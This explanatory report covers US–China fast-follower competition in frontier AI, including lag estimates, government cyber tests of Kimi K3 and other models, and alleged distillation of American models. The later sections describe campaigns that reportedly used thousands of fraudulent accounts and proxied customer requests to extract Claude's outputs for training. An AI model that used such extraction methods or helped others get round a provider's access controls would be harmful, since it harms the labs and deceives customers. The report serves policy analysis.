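# Fast-follower competition in frontier AI between the United States and China, and the case for and against a policy response

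## The question and the terms it uses

Fast-follower competition in frontier AI is the contest between the American companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models and the Chinese companies that release comparable models some months later, usually at lower prices and often free to download. It became a leading dispute in Washington after 16 July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones on several published tests. Two opposite reactions followed within a week. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, blamed American rules. He wrote that the country was "tying itself in knots" and would lose the race that way, according to Axios in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the government to step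 in, and warned in an interview that Chinese developers that had stolen from American labs could face sanctions, as SiliconANGLE reported in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Other officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of an American model. Beijing called such accusations baseless, as DW noted in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

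### How developers make a frontier model and sell it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The ones discussed here are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets their values. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the files came to 1.56 terabytes when Moonshot published them on 27 July (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

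In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer splits a vast body of text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and has the model predict every token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but is not yet much use as an assistant.

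In post-training, developers first show the model worked examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of six models, gives an unusually full account of post-training. For the largest model, the developers used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, merged the specialists' weights into one model, and refined that model with more worked examples. Worked examples can come from people or from another model, usually a stronger one. Training on another model's output is called distillation. American firms do this too. Gordon (2026) reported in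 *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that Thinking Machines, a start-up, used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the early post-training data for its own model, Inkling.

Most American developers sell access to their best models without releasing the models themselves. Consumers pay a subscription for an app. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to a model on the developer's servers and receive an answer. The developer charges by the token, at a higher rate for output than for input. The Chinese developer MiniMax charged 5 yuan ($0.75) per million input tokens and 20 yuan per million output tokens for its M4 model of December 2026, according to *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* in the state-run Global Times. The price of a finished job also depends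 on how many tokens the model uses, and one model may write three times as much as another to reach the same answer.

A developer that sells access to its models keeps control of them. It can refuse a customer, withdraw a model, or withhold its strongest system from the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, which only a small number of enterprises could use in July 2026.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately, alter it, or sell access to it, within the terms of the licence. Those terms can be light. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, the 2025 predecessor of K3, added one condition to a standard permissive licence, requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Open-weight releases also include less than open-source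 ones. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, made this point to Scientific American, and *K2-Horizon* likewise complains that developers who release weights rarely release the data or the decisions behind them. A user can run K3 without being able to find out how Moonshot developed it.

A shortage of computers partly explains why a company would give away its main product. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights let such a firm use computing power that other companies have already paid for, while it continues to sell its own subscriptions and API access. But the developer then competes with resellers of its own model. In mid-September 2026, eight providers were offering GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on OpenRouter,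 a marketplace for model access. Some charged less than Z.ai, and over one day outside providers handled 75 per cent of the tokens. These figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, as reported by the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber in *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar*.

### The companies

The leading labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, including Fable and Opus; and Google, which makes Gemini. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the top public model in late November 2026 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores models across many tests.

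Six Chinese developers matter most to the dispute. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a cheap model that came near the frontier. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Gordon put its value at over $20 billion after a funding round in May 2026, when its annual recurring revenue was a little over $200 million. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models and invests in Moonshot. Luong counted more than 100,000 variants of Qwen that outside developers had built by March 2026. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, began as an offshoot of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, as did MiniMax. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, makes the MiMo models.

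The terms "Chinese" and "open-weight" describe overlapping but different sets of models. Fortune (2026) reported in April that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had kept its models largely proprietary. In August, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max; in November, it released the successor, Qwen4-Max Preview, only by monthly subscription and with no published plan to release the weights, according to *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean comparison of three Chinese developers in OhmyNews. In the United States, OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models but keep their best ones closed.

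The Chinese developers do not act as one either. The Kimi model K3 competes with Z.ai's GLM as well as with Claude. Fortune (2026) reported in July that shares in Z.ai, which had risen by more than 1,100 per cent, fell 40 per cent in two days when K3 came out.

Epoch AI's estimates for September 2026, as relayed by DonanımHaber, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion, nearly ten times the $11 billion that Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax together make from AI. The American figure is rough because, as Epoch AI notes, the two labs count sales through cloud companies differently. When a cloud company resells their tokens, Anthropic books the full sale and OpenAI books only its own share, but no plausible correction for this would close the gap.

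### What a fast follower is

The idea belongs to management research on whether companies profit from being first. The standard reference is *First-Mover Advantages*, a 1988 paper by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery. It defines a first-mover advantage as a pioneer's ability to earn profits above its cost of capital, and traces it to three sources. A pioneer can gain a technological lead through experience, patents or secrets, acquire scarce assets before rivals seek them, and win customers who later find it hard to switch. For an AI lab, these sources would be its unpublished training methods, its contracts for chips and data centres, and the businesses that have built their software around its API.

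Lieberman and Montgomery gave as much attention to the disadvantages of going first. A later firm can free-ride on the pioneer's spending on, for instance, research or teaching buyers what the product is for. It can avoid paying for failures by waiting until the pioneer has found out which technical approach works and what people will pay for. A change in technology or in customers' needs may let it enter the market, and the pioneer may be slow to respond because it has sunk money into the old approach. Whether going first pays therefore depends on the industry and the firm, and the paper contains no general rule.

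A fast follower is a firm that builds its strategy on those disadvantages. It lets another company go first, then matches the new product soon after it appears, usually at lower cost. No agreed number of months counts as "soon", but a sensible test is whether the follower arrives while buyers would still pay extra for the pioneer's product.

A fast follower is easy to confuse with three other kinds of rival, the first of which is a rival that leads. Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that Moonshot's K3 ranked ahead of every leading American model on the day of its release in a blind comparison of front-end coding, which is building what a user sees on a web page. Moonshot led in that one skill, if only for a time. "Follower" describes a firm's position on a given capability at a given date, so a firm can follow in most capabilities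 and lead in a few.

A pure copier cannot develop the product on its own, so its progress stops when it loses access to the original. The Chinese developers do not fit that description, however much some of them may have copied. Luong writes that DeepSeek's R1 helped make two techniques standard across the industry: running only part of a model for each token, which DeepSeek did not invent, and having the model reason in steps before it answers. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) calls for sanctions on Chinese labs that obtain American output by fraud, but even he expects that ending the practice would only slow Chinese progress.

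Another kind of rival competes on price in an older class of product. Much of the demand for Chinese models has been for such products. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, likened using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". But a specialist quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* saw K3 as an attempt to shed the image of the cheap alternative.

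Price rivals and fast followers affect the leading labs' income differently. A price rival takes routine work but leaves the leader free to charge a premium for its newest model, while a fast follower shortens the time the leader can charge that premium. A fast follower becomes a price rival if its lag grows longer than the interval at which the leading labs replace their models, because it will then always be matching a model they have already replaced.

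### Three questions, often run together

Lieberman and Montgomery were asking about the profits of firms. The public dispute is about something wider, and it contains at least three questions.

The question is whether the world gains from having a close, cheap follower. An answer has to consider everyone affected: buyers in every country who pay less or can afford a good model for the first time, developers on both sides, the victims of any misuse, and future users, who lose out if lower profits slow research.

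The net gain to the United States can differ from the net gain to the world as a whole, because American labs lose profit while much of the saving goes to buyers abroad. The US total also includes the country's military and economic position relative to China, where one side's gain is largely the other's loss. Interests also differ within the United States. Thorbecke, in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, argues that open models redistribute revenue more than they reduce it, and that the revenue shifts to chipmakers, cloud companies and application makers.

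Another question is whether a given state measure, such as a ban, a subsidy or sanctions, would leave things better than they would be without it. Answering it requires facts that the other questions don't cover, namely whether the measure would work, what its downsides would be, and how Beijing would respond.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the other two, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a follower's arrival costs American labs $10 billion in profit, half from sales at home and half from sales abroad. American buyers gain $6 billion, slightly more than the labs lose at home, because lower prices also lead to more use. Buyers elsewhere gain $9 billion. If we ignore the follower's own profit and any effect on security or research, the world is $5 billion better off and the United States is $4 billion worse off. If Washington then bans the follower's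 model in the United States, the labs recover the $5 billion they lost at home, American buyers lose their $6 billion gain, and sales abroad do not change. The ban therefore increases the American loss to $5 billion. Some other figures, or a large enough security risk, would reverse this result.

The United States may also gain from cheaper models overall and gain more by stopping a particular abuse. The administration's stated position in July 2026 was close to this. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and condemned only the covert, industrial kind, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

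Sacks and Bessent both responded to K3 by treating Chinese progress as a threat to the American position, but they disagreed about the remedy. The people who disputed the threat were mostly customers and suppliers. *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that 179 start-ups told the administration that cutting off foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence". Their argument concerns what American buyers pay and does not address security. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, said that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. The leading labs also split. Thorbecke noted that Google and OpenAI signed an industry letter in defence of open models and Anthropic did not.

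On 19 October the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies over the alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI technology. A week later China's Ministry of Commerce published draft rules that would let the ministry restrict trade and investment by foreign firms it finds to have infringed Chinese trade secrets, as the law firm Steptoe reported in its *Sanctions Update* (2026). Even if every allegation of theft is true, the case for the sanctions depends on how much copying they prevent and how much China's response harms American companies.

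## How far Chinese developers are behind

A fast follower has to arrive soon, so the dispute depends partly on how many months Chinese developers are behind the leading labs. Published estimates in 2026 ranged from zero to about eight months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) put the gap at zero the day after Kimi K3 came out. Two months earlier, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models, had put it at about eight months for DeepSeek's newest model. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, and some comes from using the same word for two different quantities.

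### Lag in time and gap in level

Chinese developers trail American ones by a lag in time and a gap in capability. The lag, measured in months, is how long ago the best American model was as capable as today's best Chinese model. The gap is how much better the best American model is than the best Chinese one on the same date, measured in the test's units, such as index points or the share of tasks solved. On a chart of each country's best model over time, with capability on the vertical axis, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines and the gap is the vertical distance.

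Both measurements need a scale of capability. Epoch AI built one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by fitting a statistical model to the results of many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. The index gives each AI model a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The lag ranged from four months to a peak of 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. To get the average, Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal.

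At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, but Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026. In a later table from Epoch AI, o3 scores 147.3, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, and Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The American frontier clearly passed K2.6's level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Epoch AI's rule, applied to these scores, gives a lag of five months on the day K2.6 came out. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4), which widened the gap to nearly eight points. The five-month lag is a central estimate, because the error range on K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159.

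A lag measured this way grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model, then drops when one appears. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, attributes the recurring claims that China has caught up to this pattern, since people tend to measure the lag on the day of a Chinese release. An American release immediately widens the gap in capability but doesn't change the lag, because the date when American developers passed the current Chinese level is already fixed.

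### The estimate for open-weight models

For open-weight models, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. This figure isn't comparable with the seven months above, because it covers a different period and the open-weight group includes American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. The counting rule is also more generous. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate raised the lag to six months.

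Epoch AI's own comparison over time points the other way. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The average gap in early 2026 was eight points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points take just under seven months. That is closer to the stricter count than to the usual estimate of four months. Even the stricter count may be too low. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that leading labs sometimes withhold their most capable models, so the index doesn't include them.

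### What the government testers found

CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a method from exam design called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of the one and the difficulty of the other together. If model *i* has capability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the probability that the model solves the task is

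pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then converts the capabilities to a scale like chess ratings, on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

In April, CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, using nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would solve 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's technical report had placed V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

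Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June and did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months. These lags are for whichever Chinese developer is ahead at the time, and a typical one is further behind. In November 2025, CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as the leading Chinese model.

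CAISI is not neutral, because it tests Chinese models under a presidential plan for American leadership in AI. When it compared three older DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in the announcement that American AI "dominates". The actual finding was narrower. The best American model led on almost all of 19 benchmarks, and the difference was largest in software engineering and cyber security, where it solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

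The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no stake in showing an American lead, and its results put Chinese developers only slightly closer to the frontier. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. UK AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, which requires completing many steps in sequence without help. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when new.

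UK AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer network simulations than short tasks. It also notes that its staff made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the tests probably understate their abilities slightly. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. The narrower lag does not show how long Chinese developers will take to match those gains.

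### Kimi K3

Moonshot's K3 arrived a month after GLM-5.2. It came first in the evaluator Arena's blind comparison of front-end coding and placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) went through the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot had published. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and Sol. Moonshot said in its announcement that K3 still trailed those two models overall, though some headlines claimed more.

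A week after Kimi K3's launch, the British and American governments published a joint test of its hacking ability, which they updated in August (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One part used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The strongest American models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 never did.

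The other part was the simulated network attack that UK AISI had used before. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. TechInformed pointed out that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. K3's average run therefore probably covered less than half of the work. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best two American models had finished it six and seven times.

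The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to compare capabilities, so the versions on public sale would have refused more requests. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of the tests on it, and their overall estimate of its cyber capability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers did not give the lag in months. Still, K3 was well behind the American models and ahead of GLM-5.2 on both tests, which suggests that the United States still leads and that Chinese developers are still improving.

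### Why the tests disagree

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview show how much depends on the test. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics for schools) | Yes | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 |
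| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 41.7 | 80.1 |

Someone who looked only at the top two rows would call the models equals. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 gets about half the American score.

The usual explanation is that developers can prepare for public tests. Even without training on the answers, they can get a similar effect by adjusting the training until the model does better on a known benchmark. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models do more of this. Developers can't prepare for PortBench in this way because CAISI keeps it private. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro (43.8) and far worse than Opus 4.8 (60.7).

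Preparation can't be the only explanation, though, because CTF Archive is also public and the difference there is 26 points. Unlike the science and mathematics tests, CTF Archive is hard. When every strong model scores above 90 on a test, the scores can barely distinguish between them. PortBench is both private and hard, so its results can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of difficulty.

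Developers also choose which results to publish and how to run the tests. Moonshot ran K3 at its maximum effort setting throughout, and thezvi says this typically uses far more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests. CAISI avoids selective publication by fixing its list of benchmarks in advance, but it still has to choose some settings. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and without that prompt the scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent.

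Finally, summarising capability in a single number means assuming that a stronger model is stronger at everything. K3 led in building web pages but never took full control of a target in ExploitBench. Distillation may be one reason, since American models refuse many hacking requests and so offer fewer examples of that skill to copy. A buyer of front-end code and a defence ministry could therefore correctly report different lags for the same model.

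### Why K3 looked like a leap

A preliminary and unofficial score relayed by thezvi puts K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which came out in February and April 2026, on the overall index. That is exactly on the trend line for Chinese models and, by his reading, six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. His own estimate of the gap is at least four months, with six as his median guess. He also cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind, with later stages of training making up some of the difference.

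Because developers release models at intervals, a model that falls exactly on the trend line can still be far better than its developer's previous one. K3 was a real and sudden improvement for anyone who had been using K2.6, but it was weak evidence that Chinese developers had begun to improve faster than before. It was also the largest open-weight model yet, and thezvi attributes many of its gains to size, which Moonshot can't increase by as much again soon. An official index score with a proper error range would be needed to settle whether the pace had increased.

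### Turning a lag into a gap

A steady lag does not imply a steady gap, because the gap also depends on how fast the frontier moves. One common way to express capability is the length of the tasks a model can complete, in the time they would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader's tasks are longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If the follower is seven months behind and task length doubles every seven months, the leader can do tasks twice as long as the follower can. When the leader can do a 16-hour task, the follower can do an eight-hour one. If task length doubles every four months, the same lag makes the ratio 2^1.75, or about 3.4, and the follower can do a task of less than five hours. To keep the ratio at 2 with the faster doubling, the follower would have to cut its lag to four months.

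The difference in hours grows even when the lag stays the same. With a four-month doubling time, after one more year the leader can do a 128-hour task and the follower a 38-hour one. The lag is still seven months and the leader's task is still 3.4 times as long, but the difference has grown from 11 hours to 90.

This matters for UK AISI's finding that the lag on cyber tasks had narrowed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, a lag of eight months, the middle of the range for 2025, means the leader's tasks are twice as long as the followers'. If the doubling time had since fallen to four months, a lag of five and a half months, the middle of the newer range, would mean they are 2.6 times as long. The followers would then be further behind in relative task length, even though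 they had cut their lag by almost a third.

Epoch AI's index shows a milder version of the same result. Epoch AI reports that the frontier's rate of progress rose by 90 per cent in April 2024, so a seven-month lag now represents nearly twice as many points as before. Progress on the index has been roughly linear since then, so a constant lag has meant a constant gap of about eight points. Whether the gap is still widening therefore depends on the unit, and neither unit converts directly into what a customer would pay. For example, a firm whose jobs take two hours gains nothing from a model that can work for 128 hours if a cheaper one can already do everything the firm needs.

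These measurements all end by August 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the top-ranked public model that November. In overall capability, the Chinese developers mostly did not match a leading lab's model before the lab replaced it. By the time Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, OpenAI had already replaced it with GPT-5.4 and then GPT-5.5. On a strict reading, Z.ai is therefore a price rival in general-purpose models, and the term "fast follower" applies only to narrower skills. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are only 4.5 points apart on Epoch AI's index, and many buyers may not consider each such step a new product worth paying more for.

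## What is copied, and how much it explains

Chinese developers stay within some months of the leading labs by learning from them, doing their own research, or both. The proportions matter for policy because stopping the copying can lengthen the lag by no more than copying now shortens it.

### How knowledge passes between labs

Much of the knowledge is public. Google researchers published the original distillation method in 2015, and Chinese developers publish their work too. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, has described the training recipes of Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and other recent models stage by stage, based on papers that any competitor can read.

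Other knowledge spreads when researchers move. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, notes that a lab's private methods can often be summed up in a few sentences, which researchers remember when they change employers or countries. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

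A follower also learns by studying the product. Once a leading lab sells a model that can repair a large program unaided, rivals know that this is possible, even if they never train on the model's answers.

Technology can also be stolen, and Toner cites three cases as evidence that the labs are vulnerable. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, who had taken confidential files while working at Google, many of them about its AI chips, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. That spring, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Toner doesn't trace the OpenAI or Mercor breach to a Chinese developer. The worst case would be the theft of a model's weights, since the thief would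 then have the model itself.

Distillation gives a follower much less than that. The student model learns from the teacher's answers, and its developer never sees the teacher's weights.

### Distillation as a training method

The developer first collects prompts that exercise a skill the student lacks, such as debugging programs. The teacher answers them. The developer throws out the bad answers, for instance by running the code and keeping only what works, and then fine-tunes the student on the rest. As in pretraining, the algorithm makes the correct tokens more probable, and here the correct tokens are the ones the teacher wrote. If q(yₜ) is the student's probability for token *t* of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it, training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

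−Σₜ log q(yₜ)

The sum reaches zero only when the student would reproduce the whole answer with certainty.

In everyday use, distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of Lambert's course on post-training, distinguishes this from the older technical meaning, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Suppose a teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra a probability of 90 per cent and Sydney 8 per cent. A student trained only on the written answer learns Canberra, while one trained on the probabilities also learns that Sydney is the most likely mistake. Developers can train on probabilities when they use their own models or open weights. Customers of a closed model usually get only text, so the dispute with China is mostly about the cruder method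 of training on written answers.

A small project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an example of the everyday method. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. Reuters described the project in a review of Chinese documents that NDTV carried in November 2026.

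*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes three uses of a teacher model besides writing answers. The teacher can supply its step-by-step reasoning, clean errors out of other training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters more as tasks get harder, because checking the translation of a whole program into another language takes far more ability than checking a sum.

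Every large lab does some distillation with its own models. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialist models by reinforcement learning and then trained one model on their reasoning. Smaller developers use other companies' models as teachers. According to Lambert's *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, Nvidia distilled much of its Nemotron series from Chinese open-weight models, and the Allen Institute for AI, where Lambert works, used a mix of open and closed teachers for its Olmo models.

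### The accusations and the evidence for them

Three American labs made accusations in February 2026. TechInformed reported that OpenAI told a House committee DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning but did not say who was behind it.

Anthropic gave the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer. Anthropic said it had attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses and data attached to the requests, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. In Moonshot's case, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also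 said it had detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic later reported larger numbers. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic told lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, covered seven Chinese developers.

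| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
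| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

These counts are a poor guide to how much training data the developers obtained. Some exchanges only cleaned or graded data that the developer already had. Others began as questions from the developers' own customers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed such questions to Claude without telling the customers, returned Claude's answers as their own, and kept at least some of them for training. The counts may also be too low, because they leave out any campaigns Anthropic missed.

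Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and supports tighter controls on chip sales to China, and outsiders can't check its logs. But its account is specific, and the other two labs reported similar activity. Even before the September figures came out, Toner called the evidence of Chinese distillation strong.

The evidence about Kimi K3 is weaker. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform built for large-scale distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that nobody had shown any evidence.

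The Japanese technology site ASCII.jp reported in *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留* (2026) that Fable went on sale on 1 July, 15 days before K3 appeared. Some doubted that this left enough time to copy it. But Anthropic was restoring access to Fable at the start of July, after the US government lifted export controls on it, so customers had already been able to use the model for a time. Two weeks could also be enough to collect answers for a last round of fine-tuning, though not to shape K3's pretraining, so even if Kratsios is right, Fable can account for only part of what K3 can do.

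K3 also sometimes identified itself as Claude. After a screenshot of this spread online, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, sampled the model's answers and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A model might well do this if it was trained on Claude's answers, on web pages full of them, or on the output of another model that had learned from Claude. The test also can't distinguish Fable from an older Claude model.

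Anthropic's September account describes campaigns against the Opus models and does not mention K3. Moonshot allegedly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, the vast majority of them to Opus. The evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude in some form is therefore fairly good, but the claim that K3 came from Fable still rests mainly on information that the government says it holds.

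Reuters found evidence of distillation that doesn't depend on an accuser's logs. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba researchers, for example, described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate and refine training material for smaller Qwen models. Official policy encourages distillation in manufacturing as a way to make AI cheaper, but the government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. The review shows that distillation is common and often done openly, but it can't show how much distillation contributed to any leading Chinese model.

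### What Moonshot and Beijing denied

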